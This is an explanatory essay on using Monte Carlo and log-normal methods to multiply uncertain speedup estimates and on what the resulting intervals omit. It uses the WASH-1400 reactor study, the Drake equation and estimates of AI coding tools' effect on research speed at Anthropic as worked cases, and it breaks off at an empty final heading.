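# Multiplying uncertain speedup estimates with Monte Carlo models, and what the resulting intervals leave out

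## How uncertain speedups are multiplied together

A speedup is the ratio of a new pace to an old one, so a team that now does a year's work in six months has a speedup of 2x. Forecasters have lately put a good deal of work into estimating how much AI systems speed up research on AI itself. Nobody can measure this speedup directly, so forecasters usually break it into factors that multiply together and put a range on each one. A Monte Carlo model then multiplies the factors thousands of times, each time picking a new random value for every factor from its range. The result is a distribution of possible totals, which forecasters summarise with a middle value and an interval, most often the one that holds 90% or 95% of the results.

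The technique is much older than its use on AI. Metrologists, who study measurement, use it to put error bars on laboratory results, and risk analysts use it to estimate how often people's exposure to a pollutant will pass a dangerous level.

A forecaster must first define what is getting faster. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the speedup as the number of weeks of a company's algorithmic progress without AI that would equal one week with it, so five weeks means a 5x speedup. This definition covers a whole company's progress, and other definitions give different numbers for the same workplace. METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, surveyed people who use AI tools and separated "speed", the difference in how long tasks take, from "value", which is what the respondent, the team or its leadership would find worthwhile. Someone who finishes a chart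 in a tenth of the time gains a lot of speed but little value if the chart was hardly worth making.

The distinction between researcher uplift and research speedup also matters for nearly every estimate of AI progress. Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they produce with it. Research speedup is how many times faster overall technical progress goes, which also depends on computing power. Kwa (2026) links the two with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speedup is roughly uplift to the power 0.55 multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held constant, a researcher uplift of 4x gives a research speedup of only about 2.1x, so confusing the two can cause a larger error than any mistake in the sampling.

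### The procedure, step by step

The standard technical guide is JCGM (2008), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, a group of international scientific and standards bodies. It divides the work into formulating the problem, propagating the uncertainty through it and summarising the result. For a product of speedups, this takes six steps.

1. Write down the formula that connects the factors to the total.
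2. Turn each factor's range into a probability distribution.
3. Pick one random value for each factor. One such set of values, with the total it gives, is a draw.
4. Multiply the values and store the total.
5. Repeat many times, then sort the totals from smallest to largest.
6. Read off the percentiles. With 10,000 draws, the 500th and the 9,500th totals are the ends of the 90% interval, and the median lies halfway down the list.

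A hypothetical laboratory's weekly progress equals the number of experiments it runs, times the share that work, times the average gain from one that works. A forecaster thinks AI has roughly doubled each of these factors, and is 90% sure that each true multiplier lies between 1x (no change) and 4x. One random draw of the three multipliers might give 1.6, 2.9 and 2.1, for a total speedup of 9.7x. The next might give 0.9, 2.4 and 1.3, for a total of 2.8x.

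The three factors in the formula can be multiplied because each one scales whatever the others deliver. Many speedups don't combine this way. If AI doubles the pace of coding and also doubles the pace of everything else a researcher does, the researcher gets twice as much done in a week, not four times as much. A simulation that multiplied the two numbers would still run without error. Doubt about the formula itself is called structural uncertainty. It usually gets too little attention, and steps 2 to 6 don't account for it.

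All the analyst's judgement goes into choosing the formula and the input distributions. As JCGM points out, those choices mathematically fix the distribution of the output. The draws are only a way to compute that distribution.

### Why logarithms help

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and sums of uncertain quantities are easy to handle. This is one reason forecasters like the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It suits a quantity known "to within a factor of two" because it rules out negative values and makes a value below half the median as likely as one above double the median.

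A log-normal distribution is defined by its median and its log standard deviation (the standard deviation of the logarithm), and both follow from a 90% range that runs from a to b. The median is √(ab), because its logarithm is midway between ln a and ln b. The log standard deviation is ln(b/a)/3.29, because the middle 90% of a bell curve spans 3.29 standard deviations, 1.645 on each side of the centre.

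The relation √(ab) also gives a quick check on published estimates. If a forecaster states a central value and a log-normal range, the central value should be close to the square root of the product of the range's endpoints. *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, part of the documentation for the health simulation framework Vivarium, attributes any gap to rounding if the range came from a log-normal distribution. A large gap means that the range probably came from a different distribution.

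In the laboratory example, each factor has a median of √(1 × 4) = 2 and a log standard deviation of ln(4)/3.29 = 0.421. The medians multiply to give 8. For independent factors, the squares of the log standard deviations add, so the total has a log standard deviation of √(3 × 0.421²) = 0.730. The 90% interval extends 1.645 log standard deviations either side of the median, so its ends are 8 divided and multiplied by e^(1.645 × 0.730) = 3.32, or about 2.4x and 26.6x.

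When all the ranges are equally wide, the combined range is quick to calculate. Each factor here is uncertain by a multiple of 2 in either direction, so three together are uncertain by a multiple of 2 to the power √3, which is again 3.32. The exponent is the square root of the number of factors because a low value of one factor often offsets a high value of another.

Multiplying the end points instead gives 1x to 64x. That is the right 90% interval only if the factors are perfectly correlated. If they are independent, about 99.6% of draws fall between 1x and 64x, and all three factors exceed 4x at once in one draw out of 8,000.

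Log-normal estimates can be multiplied without a simulation. Slob (1994) gave the formulas in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* and noted that a desk calculator can evaluate them. Monte Carlo models are useful when the inputs don't follow a simple distribution or the formula is more than a product. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, give one quantity a 15% chance of being exactly zero and a log-normal distribution otherwise. The log-normal formulas fail there because zero has no logarithm.

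The product of several inputs is often close to log-normal even when the inputs themselves are not. Adding many independent quantities tends to produce a bell curve (the central limit theorem), and the University of Texas at Austin lecture notes *Lognormal Distribution* prove the version for products by taking logarithms and applying the theorem. But the approximation can fail when there are only a few factors. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) multiplied seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. One factor had a distribution with two humps, and the product kept a two-part shape. Speedup models often have fewer than seven factors, so a single input with an unusual distribution can change the shape of the result.

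### The mean is not the median

The median total in the example is 8x, but the mean of the draws is about 10.4x, because totals can't fall below zero while a few reach 50x or more and raise the mean. The mean of a log-normal distribution equals its median times e^(s²/2), where s is the log standard deviation, so the gap widens quickly as uncertainty grows.

*The Effect Size in Uncertainty Analysis* describes the same problem in health economics, where analysts draw a treatment's effect from a log-normal distribution centred on its published value. The average of their draws is always higher than that value.

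The mean of a product can be far above its median. Sandberg and colleagues got a mean of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32 from the same set of draws. They also give a toy example with nine independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine midpoints gives one in a billion, which is also the mean of the product. The median is about one in 11 billion, so most draws fall well below the number a forecaster would get by multiplying nine sensible best guesses.

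The same draws can give different 90% intervals, depending on the method. The common method cuts 5% from each end of the sorted list, which gives the 2.4x to 26.6x above. Another option in JCGM is the shortest interval that holds 90% of the draws, which for the laboratory runs from about 1.1x to 20.6x. The first interval makes the forecaster seem nearly certain of at least a doubling, while the second includes the possibility of almost no speedup.

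### Factors that move together

Independence is an assumption, and for speedups often a doubtful one. A forecaster who has overrated AI systems in general will probably have overrated their help with running experiments and with choosing them. Correlation between the factors' logarithms measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. With s₁, s₂ and so on for the log standard deviations, and ρ₁₂ for the correlation between factors 1 and 2, the log standard deviation of the total, S, satisfies

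S² = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + 2ρ₁₂s₁s₂ + 2ρ₁₃s₁s₃ + 2ρ₂₃s₂s₃.

If every correlation in the example is 0.5, the right-hand side doubles, from three times 0.421² to six times. The 90% interval widens to about 1.5x to 44x. The median stays at 8x, but the mean rises to 13.6x. If every correlation is 1, the interval widens to 1x to 64x, the same result as multiplying the end points.

Negative correlation narrows the interval. It can arise when factors compete for a scarce resource, such as researchers' attention, so that a large gain in one limits the gain in another. With a correlation of −0.25 between every pair of factors, the laboratory's interval shrinks to about 3.4x to 18.7x. Three factors cannot have correlations below −0.5 between every pair, and at exactly −0.5 their variations cancel and every draw gives 8x.

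To include correlation in a Monte Carlo model, the analyst draws the linked factors from a joint distribution instead of drawing each one separately. JCGM also suggests avoiding the correlation by rewriting the linked inputs in terms of more basic quantities that are independent. For speedups, one such quantity might be the general ability of the AI systems, which would affect each factor differently.

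A single correlation figure doesn't fully describe how two factors move together. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, calculates how often the product of two log-normal quantities, with medians of 2 and 5 and fairly narrow spreads, exceeds 14. If the two are independent, it does so 6.5% of the time. If nothing is known about how they depend on each other, the figure could be anything from zero to 25%. Trying every correlation from −1 to 1 does not cover that whole range, because two quantities can be linked in the tails and nowhere else. Even a correlation of zero is compatible with many kinds of dependence. A wrong assumption about dependence may have little effect on the middle of a forecast, but the chance of an extreme speedup is much more sensitive to it.

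### What "1 to 4" means

Miscalibrated ranges are another source of error, though they get less discussion than dependence. Experts' ranges often turn out to be too narrow. Suppose the forecaster's three "90%" ranges were really 50% ranges, so that the truth would fall outside each one half the time. Each log standard deviation then rises from 0.421 to 1.03, and the 90% interval for the total becomes about 0.4x to 150x. The median is still 8x, and nobody could have detected the problem from the original output.

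A milder version of this mistake can happen without overconfidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland state 80% ranges for many of their inputs, but Squiggle, a programming language for estimates of this kind, turns "1 to 4" into a log-normal distribution with 90% of its probability between the two numbers. Multiplying three 80% ranges of 1 to 4 in Squiggle therefore gives a 90% interval of 2.4x to 26.6x, when the ranges as stated imply 1.7x to 37x.

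The modeler must also choose the shape of each distribution. *Input Types*, a manual page for the spreadsheet-like forecasting tool Guesstimate, lists three options for a range that the user types in. A log-normal or normal distribution places 90% of the probability inside the range, and a uniform distribution places all of it there. The normal distribution is a poor fit for a speedup known only to within a factor of two. For a range of 1 to 4, it makes about three values in a thousand negative, and a negative speedup is meaningless.

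Forecasters also use the log-uniform distribution, which has hard limits a and b and gives equal probability to ranges that span the same ratio. A log-uniform factor between 1 and 4 is as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, whereas an ordinary uniform distribution puts two thirds of the probability between 2 and 4. The log-uniform median is √(ab), as with the log-normal, and its log standard deviation is ln(b/a)/3.46. The table gives the total speedup for three independent factors under each treatment.

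| Treatment of "1 to 4" | Median | Mean | 90% interval | Exceeded by one draw in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal, as a 90% range | 8 | 10.4 | 2.4 to 26.6 | 76 |
| Log-uniform, as hard limits | 8 | 10.1 | 2.5 to 25.3 | 50 |
| Uniform, as hard limits | 13.2 | 15.6 | 4.1 to 35.9 | 56 |

Log-normal and log-uniform inputs give almost the same 90% interval but differ in the tails. The log-uniform version has hard limits, so its total can't exceed 64x, while the log-normal version exceeds 64x in about two draws per thousand. The choice of shape may therefore determine the estimate when a model is used to judge the chance of an extreme speedup. Uniform inputs also change the middle of the distribution, raising the median from 8x to 13x even though the forecaster entered the same numbers.

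When only the two limits are known, JCGM recommends a uniform distribution, on the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the distribution that assumes least beyond the stated facts. Ferson objects that it still assumes too much. He asked an email list of risk analysts what can be said about the product of two quantities when one is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other between 0.3 and 0.5. About two thirds of the 55 who replied multiplied the end points and answered 0.06 to 0.2. Nearly a third proposed a probabilistic method, mostly uniform inputs in a Monte Carlo model. That method gives a distribution concentrated in the middle of the range, which nothing in the problem justifies.

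Ferson and JCGM disagree about what a probability is. Ferson thinks a risk analysis should report how often harmful events happen, not the analyst's beliefs, while JCGM treats a distribution as describing what someone knows. Ferson allows that a uniform distribution may be reasonable when the unknown is a single number rather than something that varies across a population. The speedup at one company over one period is a single number, so his objection has less force here. But the bunching still comes from the analyst's assumptions, and a reader can't tell how much those assumptions narrowed the interval.

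### More draws, same ignorance

The results of a Monte Carlo model vary randomly from run to run. The top of the laboratory's interval shifts by about 0.4 between runs with 10,000 draws, and by about 0.04 with a million. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so each extra digit of precision requires a hundred times as many draws. JCGM advises at least 100,000 draws for a 90% interval, and notes that a million will often fix the width of a 95% interval to one or two significant digits. A million draws take a few seconds for a simple product.

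Extra draws remove only this uncertainty. They cannot correct a range that was too narrow or a formula with a factor missing. Ferson writes that his warning about dependence holds "even with infinitely many replications". In *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, Forgan (2008) simulates the Milky Way 100 times for each hypothesis so that the results have a "well-defined sample mean", but he describes his inputs on the evolution of life as "essentially pure conjecture". Averaging many runs can give a result that is precise to several digits but still depends on those guesses.

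### Confidence intervals and ranges of draws

Forecasters commonly call the interval from such a model a "confidence interval", or CI. The term has a narrower meaning in statistics, where a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would produce intervals containing the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The 95% describes the procedure, which requires a sample.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Kwa reports that, for the ten programmers who had both kinds of task, AI multiplied the number of lines of code they added by between 1.22 and 2.57 (95% confidence interval). That interval accounts for sampling error but not for changes in AI tools since the trial, and Kwa declines to conclude much from it about newer systems.

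Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers alone would need "2 years (80% CI 1 to 4; lognormal)" to supply the research skills that a superhuman AI coder might still lack, if training those skills takes no extra computing power. The range records what the two forecasters believed and was not calculated from a sample. They have since added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Such judgement often blends several kinds of evidence. In 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind that forecast, used a median of 2x for the current speedup of coding. Daniel Kokotajlo reached that figure by weighing a trial, a company's internal survey and another researcher's private estimate, which is a reasonable way to choose an input but not a sampling procedure.

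JCGM asks authors to call the range that comes out of a Monte Carlo model a "coverage interval", not a "confidence interval", to avoid confusion with the statistical term. A more explicit name is "within-model interval", meaning the range that holds a stated share of the draws, assuming the formula and the input ranges are right. A forecaster's overall uncertainty is usually wider because it also has to allow for the formula or the input ranges being wrong. If a model multiplies one factor with a confidence interval from a trial by another whose range is a guess, the result is a within-model interval, however good the trial was.

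## Two older cases: reactor accidents and civilisations in the galaxy

In 1975 American engineers published a range for the frequency of core melts in commercial water-cooled reactors, although none had yet happened. Reviewers later examined their method, and the accidents since then provide a rough check on the range. A 2018 estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy has had no such check, and its result depends mostly on how wide a range three researchers gave to a single factor.

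### Multiplying failure rates

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, took about 60 people three years. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed it. His team estimated the probability of a meltdown by combining failure rates for pumps, valves and pipes, mostly from other industries' records. They could not estimate it from past meltdowns, because reactors of the kind they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) and none had melted any fuel.

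They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works or fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. A fault tree starts from the failure of a single system and works back to the component failures that could cause it. If any one of several component failures is enough to cause it, their probabilities roughly add. If all of them have to happen together, their probabilities multiply, provided the failures are independent.

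For example, the team estimated that a plant loses its outside electricity supply about 0.2 times a year. The backup pumps that should then remove heat from the reactor fail with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the outside supply stays off for more than an hour with a probability of 0.2. Multiplying the three gives 6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or one melt by this route in about 170,000 reactor-years.

Each failure rate had a log-normal range. Most ranges spanned a factor of 10 or 100 from bottom to top, and a few spanned a factor of 1,000. A Monte Carlo model carried these ranges through the trees. The team found that with ranges this wide, the exact shape of the distribution had little effect on the results.

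Adding up the sequences gave a core-melt frequency of about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction, which for core melt gives a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000 per reactor per year.

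That range is narrower than many of the input ranges, partly because the total sums many sequences, whose errors tend to offset one another if they are independent. A mistake shared by all the sequences would not cancel out this way.

### Failures with a common cause

Independence matters even more inside a sequence. Suppose an earthquake has a one in 1,000 chance of disabling each of two safety systems. The chance of losing both is one in a million if they fail independently, but one in 1,000 if whatever disables one always disables the other. Engineers call multiple failures with a single origin a common-cause or common-mode failure. The origin might be a shared power supply, a manufacturing defect or an operator who makes the same mistake twice.

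Rasmussen's team built the dependencies they could identify into the trees. If the failure of one system would disable another, they gave the second failure a probability of one. They also raised failure rates where systems shared equipment. In the electricity example, the backup pumps fail with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁵ when outside power is available and nearly four times that without it. This is largely because some of the pumps rely on emergency generators when outside power is lost, including one that two reactors shared.

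When the team suspected a dependency but couldn't model it, they often took the geometric mean of two extreme cases. For the earthquake, the extremes were one in a million and one in 1,000, which gave a geometric mean of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the team assigned it an uncertainty of a factor of 30 each way.

They used the same method to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. One rod fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴. At one extreme, the failures are independent, and the probability that all three fail is 10⁻¹². At the other, the team assumed that when one rod fails, all of them fail 1% of the time, which gives 10⁻⁶. The geometric mean of the two is 10⁻⁹.

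The Commission later appointed a seven-member committee, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the lower figure absurd and saw no reason to think the truth lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two figures is 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the team's answer.

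The ordinary average is also the right one for someone who thinks the two models equally likely. To get the geometric mean, 10⁻⁹, from a weighted average, a forecaster would have to give the common-cause model a weight of only one in 1,000. Choosing the geometric mean as a compromise therefore means nearly dismissing the common-cause failures that worried the engineers.

Real reactors also provided some evidence. During a test, operators in Germany found that the emergency shutdown system of an American-designed reactor was not working. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so the chance of the system being out of action when needed is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. Lewis and colleagues noted that this was four to five times the figure in WASH-1400.

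### Why the reviewers thought the range too narrow

The committee included both critics and defenders of the study. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bands, a factor of five, were too narrow. They declined to suggest a replacement.

Common-cause failure was one of their reasons. Another was that the team had sometimes derived a whole distribution from a few data points. The final range also omitted some uncertainties, including those for the control rods and for some of the ways the containment building could fail. The team had studied only two reactors in detail, then applied the results to 98 others without widening the range. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of a melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten. Many other reactors lacked this device in 1975.

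The committee was much less worried about the log-normal distribution. Some of the fits were poor, but the committee thought the choice of distribution was unlikely to make an estimate wrong by more than a factor of two or three.

They also found errors that overstated the risk. The team had often chosen cautious values for uncertain inputs, as regulators do. It had also left out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, as they did at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, when a fire disabled many of its safety systems.

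Browns Ferry is also an example of structural uncertainty. The last four of the reactor's pressure-relief valves failed five and a half hours into the fire, and an earlier failure would have been more dangerous. Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of an earlier failure at 63%, by assuming that the valves fail at random with an average lifetime of five and a half hours. In fact, the valves ran on compressed air from a shared tank, and they failed when the tank ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the same formula gives a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next. Using a range for the average lifetime would not have fixed the estimate, because the formula itself was wrong.

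The team had not treated fire as an important cause of melts. After Browns Ferry, they estimated that fires might add about 20% to the total and considered this well within the existing uncertainty. The committee was still not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people were minor causes. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

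Others thought the committee was too harsh. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12. But it also argued that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, so it disagreed with the committee mainly about the central estimate. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen himself agreed that the study had understated the uncertainty.

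Widening the range would also have raised the mean. A log-normal estimate with a median of one in 20,000 and a 90% range of a factor of five each way has a mean of about one in 12,000. With a range of a factor of 20 each way, the mean is about one in 3,800. A committee that accepted the study's median but widened its range from the first to the second should therefore have expected about three times as many melts.

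### What the accident record can show

The first core melt in a commercial reactor of this kind happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, six months after the committee reported. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks, unplanned shutdowns and human error as important contributors to the risk, and the committee had complained that regulators were giving them too little attention. The accident involved all three, so the study's ranking of dangers held up well here, whatever the faults of its absolute numbers.

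The frequency is harder to judge. The committee's 659 reactor-years covered American and foreign water-cooled reactors. If the total had reached 1,000 by the time of the accident, the observed rate was one melt in 1,000 reactor-years, which is 20 times the study's estimate and four times the top of its range. But the 90% confidence interval from a single event runs from about one in 20,000 to one in 200, and the study's estimate is at the lower end. If that estimate was correct, the chance of at least one melt in 1,000 reactor-years was about 5%, compared with 22% at the top of the study's range. Stopping the count just after an accident also makes the rate look higher than it is.

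In 2011 a tsunami led to melts in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. By then water-cooled reactors worldwide had run for roughly 10,000 reactor-years, not counting reactors of Chernobyl's different design. The study's central estimate implies half a melt in that time, and the top of its range implies 2.5. Four reactors had melted, a rate of one in 2,500 reactor-years, which is outside the range, but they melted in only two accidents, and counting accidents gives a rate of one in 5,000, which is inside it.

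The three melts at Fukushima had a common cause, so a statistical test should preferably count them as one accident, which makes two in total. Two accidents give a 90% confidence interval for the accident rate from about one in 28,000 to one in 1,600. The record therefore suggests the study's central estimate was too low but doesn't rule it out. The record is much harder to reconcile with the view that the estimate was 12 times too high, because the chance of two accidents would then have been only about one in 1,000.

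The comparison is not entirely fair to Rasmussen's team, who had studied American plants and advised against applying their results to more than 100 reactors or beyond five to ten years. Even so, *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) relied on far too few events when it concluded from operating experience that the core-melt probability could not be an underestimate.

Near misses provide more data. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, a 1982 study for the Commission screened 19,400 reports of events from 1969 to 1979 and found 52 that posed a significant risk of core damage. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

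### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake's equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

The table defines each factor and gives the range Sandberg and colleagues chose for it. All the ranges are log-uniform except the one for life.

| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R* | Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
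| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| n_e | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| f_l | Share of habitable planets where life arises | Calculated from a log-normal rate |
| f_i | Share of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| f_c | Share of those with a detectable civilisation | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | Years for which a civilisation stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

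People who use the equation usually enter one best guess for each factor. Many of them get a large N and then wonder why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the puzzle comes from using single best guesses. Multiplying them gives one number and hides the chance that one or two factors are so small that N is close to zero.

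In their nine-factor toy example, the midpoints give each star a one in a billion chance of having a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have an expected 100 civilisations, and the chance of it being empty would be e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range of 0 to 0.2, the expected number of civilisations is below one in about a quarter of draws. Each draw gives its own chance of an empty galaxy. For example, if a draw gives one civilisation per 200 billion stars, the expected number is 0.5 and the chance of an empty galaxy is 61%. Averaged over all the draws, the chance is 21.45%, compared with almost zero when the uncertainty is ignored.

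### Two estimates of the chance that we are alone

Sandberg and colleagues then used real estimates in two ways. The first drew on the published literature, where values of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million. For each of the seven factors, they collected the values that different researchers had used, picked one at random and multiplied the picks together. Repeating this many times gave a median N of 100 and a mean of 53 million. N was below one in 30% of cases, which they treat as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. In 10% of cases N was below 10⁻¹⁰, which would probably make us alone in the observable universe.

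This method treats disagreement between researchers as a measure of uncertainty. It can understate the uncertainty if most of them share an assumption, and one outlying estimate can stretch the lower tail. Resampling the published values to check for the second problem gave an interval of 27% to 52% for the chance that N is below one.

Their other simulation used the ranges in the table, which reflect their own judgement of the science. It gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

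The factor for life, f_l, largely determines these results. Sandberg and colleagues model the start of life as a random event whose rate per planet has a log-normal distribution, with a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Life arises on most habitable planets in about half the draws and is rarer, usually far rarer, in the rest. The other six factors together have a standard deviation of only about 2.6 orders of magnitude, so the rate at which life starts accounts for more than 99% of the variance in the logarithm of the product. This figure ignores the fact that f_l can't exceed one.

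Sandberg and colleagues tested this by setting every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, and the chance that N is below one was still 41%. They present this as a sign that the result is robust. It is robust to the other six factors, but less so to the width of the range for life. The table shows roughly what happens if that range is narrower and the rest of their model stays the same.

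| Standard deviation of the rate of life, in orders of magnitude | Chance of being alone in the galaxy | Chance of being alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (their choice) | 52% | 38% |
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 5 | 31% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | Below 0.1% |

The paper's main point, that an empty galaxy would be no great surprise, holds even when the standard deviation is narrowed to two orders of magnitude, because uncertainty about how long civilisations last is enough to leave a real chance of one. Its claim about the observable universe fails under the same narrowing, because it needs a range for the origin of life that few people would have thought to write down.

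The effect of moving the centre of the range depends on how wide the range is. With the range they chose, raising the median rate by ten orders of magnitude makes little difference, as they note. With a standard deviation of two, the same change would make life almost certain on every habitable planet and cut the chance that we are alone in the galaxy to about 10%.

### Is the range for life too wide?

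The argument for such a wide range is that little is known about the chemistry. The volume of suitable material on a young planet might vary by 20 orders of magnitude, depending on whether life needs a deep ocean or a thin, heated film. The rate at which life starts per unit of volume is far less certain. If life has to start with a random search for a working molecule, the waiting time grows exponentially with the molecule's size, so even modest uncertainty about the size makes the rate hugely uncertain.

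Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with protein folding. A medium-sized protein would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to find its shape by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has selected ones whose physics guides them towards the right shape. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a similar shortcut before life began would need a different, speculative mechanism, because nothing had evolved yet. The example is a good reason to include extremely low rates, but a weaker reason to choose any particular standard deviation, because the only process in it that anyone has observed, the folding of real proteins, is fast.

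Another possible objection is that the factors may be correlated. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel showed that strong enough correlation can affect related arguments about where the improbable step on the way to a visible civilisation lies. Sandberg and colleagues replied by modelling two physical causes of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts, and found only modest effects. That fits the formula for correlated factors, in which correlation matters little when one factor contributes nearly all the spread.

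Researchers have also disagreed about how to represent extreme ignorance. The physicist Max Tegmark had earlier treated every order of magnitude of the distance between civilisations as equally likely, and concluded that we are probably alone in the observable universe. Brian Lacki proposed a different starting distribution, spread evenly over the logarithm of the logarithm. Sandberg and colleagues say they avoid such an abstract choice by starting from the science of each factor. But their figure of 50 orders of magnitude is still a judgement, and the table above shows how much the results depend on it.

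Nobody has detected another civilisation, and allowing for this raises the probability that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to between 53% and 99.6%. The low figure uses only a search of 1,000 nearby stars. The high one assumes that civilisations would have spread across the galaxy and reached us by now. In each case the estimate for the factor for life changes most, because it is the most uncertain. Its median falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the lack of detections is weak evidence about humanity's own prospects, though this could change if the uncertainty about the steps before civilisation were less than seven orders of magnitude.

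The two cases call for different checks. Reviewers of WASH-1400 thought its range was too narrow because the team had left out uncertainties and handled common-cause failures badly. The remedy was to look for what was missing and to keep comparing the estimate with accidents and near misses. Nothing obvious is missing from the galaxy model, but its range for how often life arises is so wide that almost any observation would fit. A useful check for this model is to narrow that range and see which conclusions still hold.

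## From lines of code to research speed at Anthropic

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much AI coding tools speed up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. His calculation has three inputs, so a reader can check it by hand and see how each input affects the result.

Kwa starts with a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers merged (added to the shared codebase) on average 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, roughly the median answer of the people he asked. He then applies Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, because progress also needs computing power.

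- Researcher uplift: 8^0.5 = 2.83
- Research speedup: 2.83^0.55 = 1.77

Eight times as much code therefore yields less than twice as much research. These opinions are Kwa's own, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He doesn't fully trust the 2.83 either. Because of several problems with the data, he prefers a central estimate of about 2.5x for uplift from coding tools alone.

### Speeding up part of a job

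When AI speeds up only part of a job, the whole job speeds up by less. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other half writing four pull requests (proposed changes to code). AI doubles the engineer's speed on pull requests but doesn't help with documents. The same work now takes six hours, so the speedup is 8/6, or 1.33x.

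Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI made pull requests 8 times faster, the engineer's day would shrink to 4.5 hours, a speedup of 1.78x. Even infinitely fast coding would give only 2x, because the documents would still take four hours. Human code review has already become a bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic as the volume of code has grown.

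Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) combine the stages of a research project in the same way in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divide the time that AI can shorten by an acceleration factor, then add the time that nothing can shorten, such as waiting for cells to grow. In their example, a 36-month project has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, three of which are fixed by biology. They think current AI could double the pace of both kinds of work, which would cut the project to 19.5 months, a speedup of about 1.8x.

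For a much more capable future AI, they assume a 100x speedup on cognitive work and 25x on laboratory work. The project then takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, which is 10x faster overall. Multiplying the two speedups would instead give 2,500x.

The fixed three months take up 83% of the shortened project, so they affect the overall speedup far more than the two large accelerations do. Halving both accelerations lowers the overall speedup only from 10x to 8.6x, but doubling the fixed time to six months lowers it to 5.6x. A Monte Carlo model with wide ranges for the accelerations and a single value for the fixed time would produce a narrow interval that leaves out the main uncertainty.

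The fixed time is probably also too short. Hebenstreit and colleagues class publication as cognitive work that AI could speed up 100 times, but they cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. Seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted thought the assumed accelerations for running experiments and for generating hypotheses were too high.

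### Old tasks, new tasks and value

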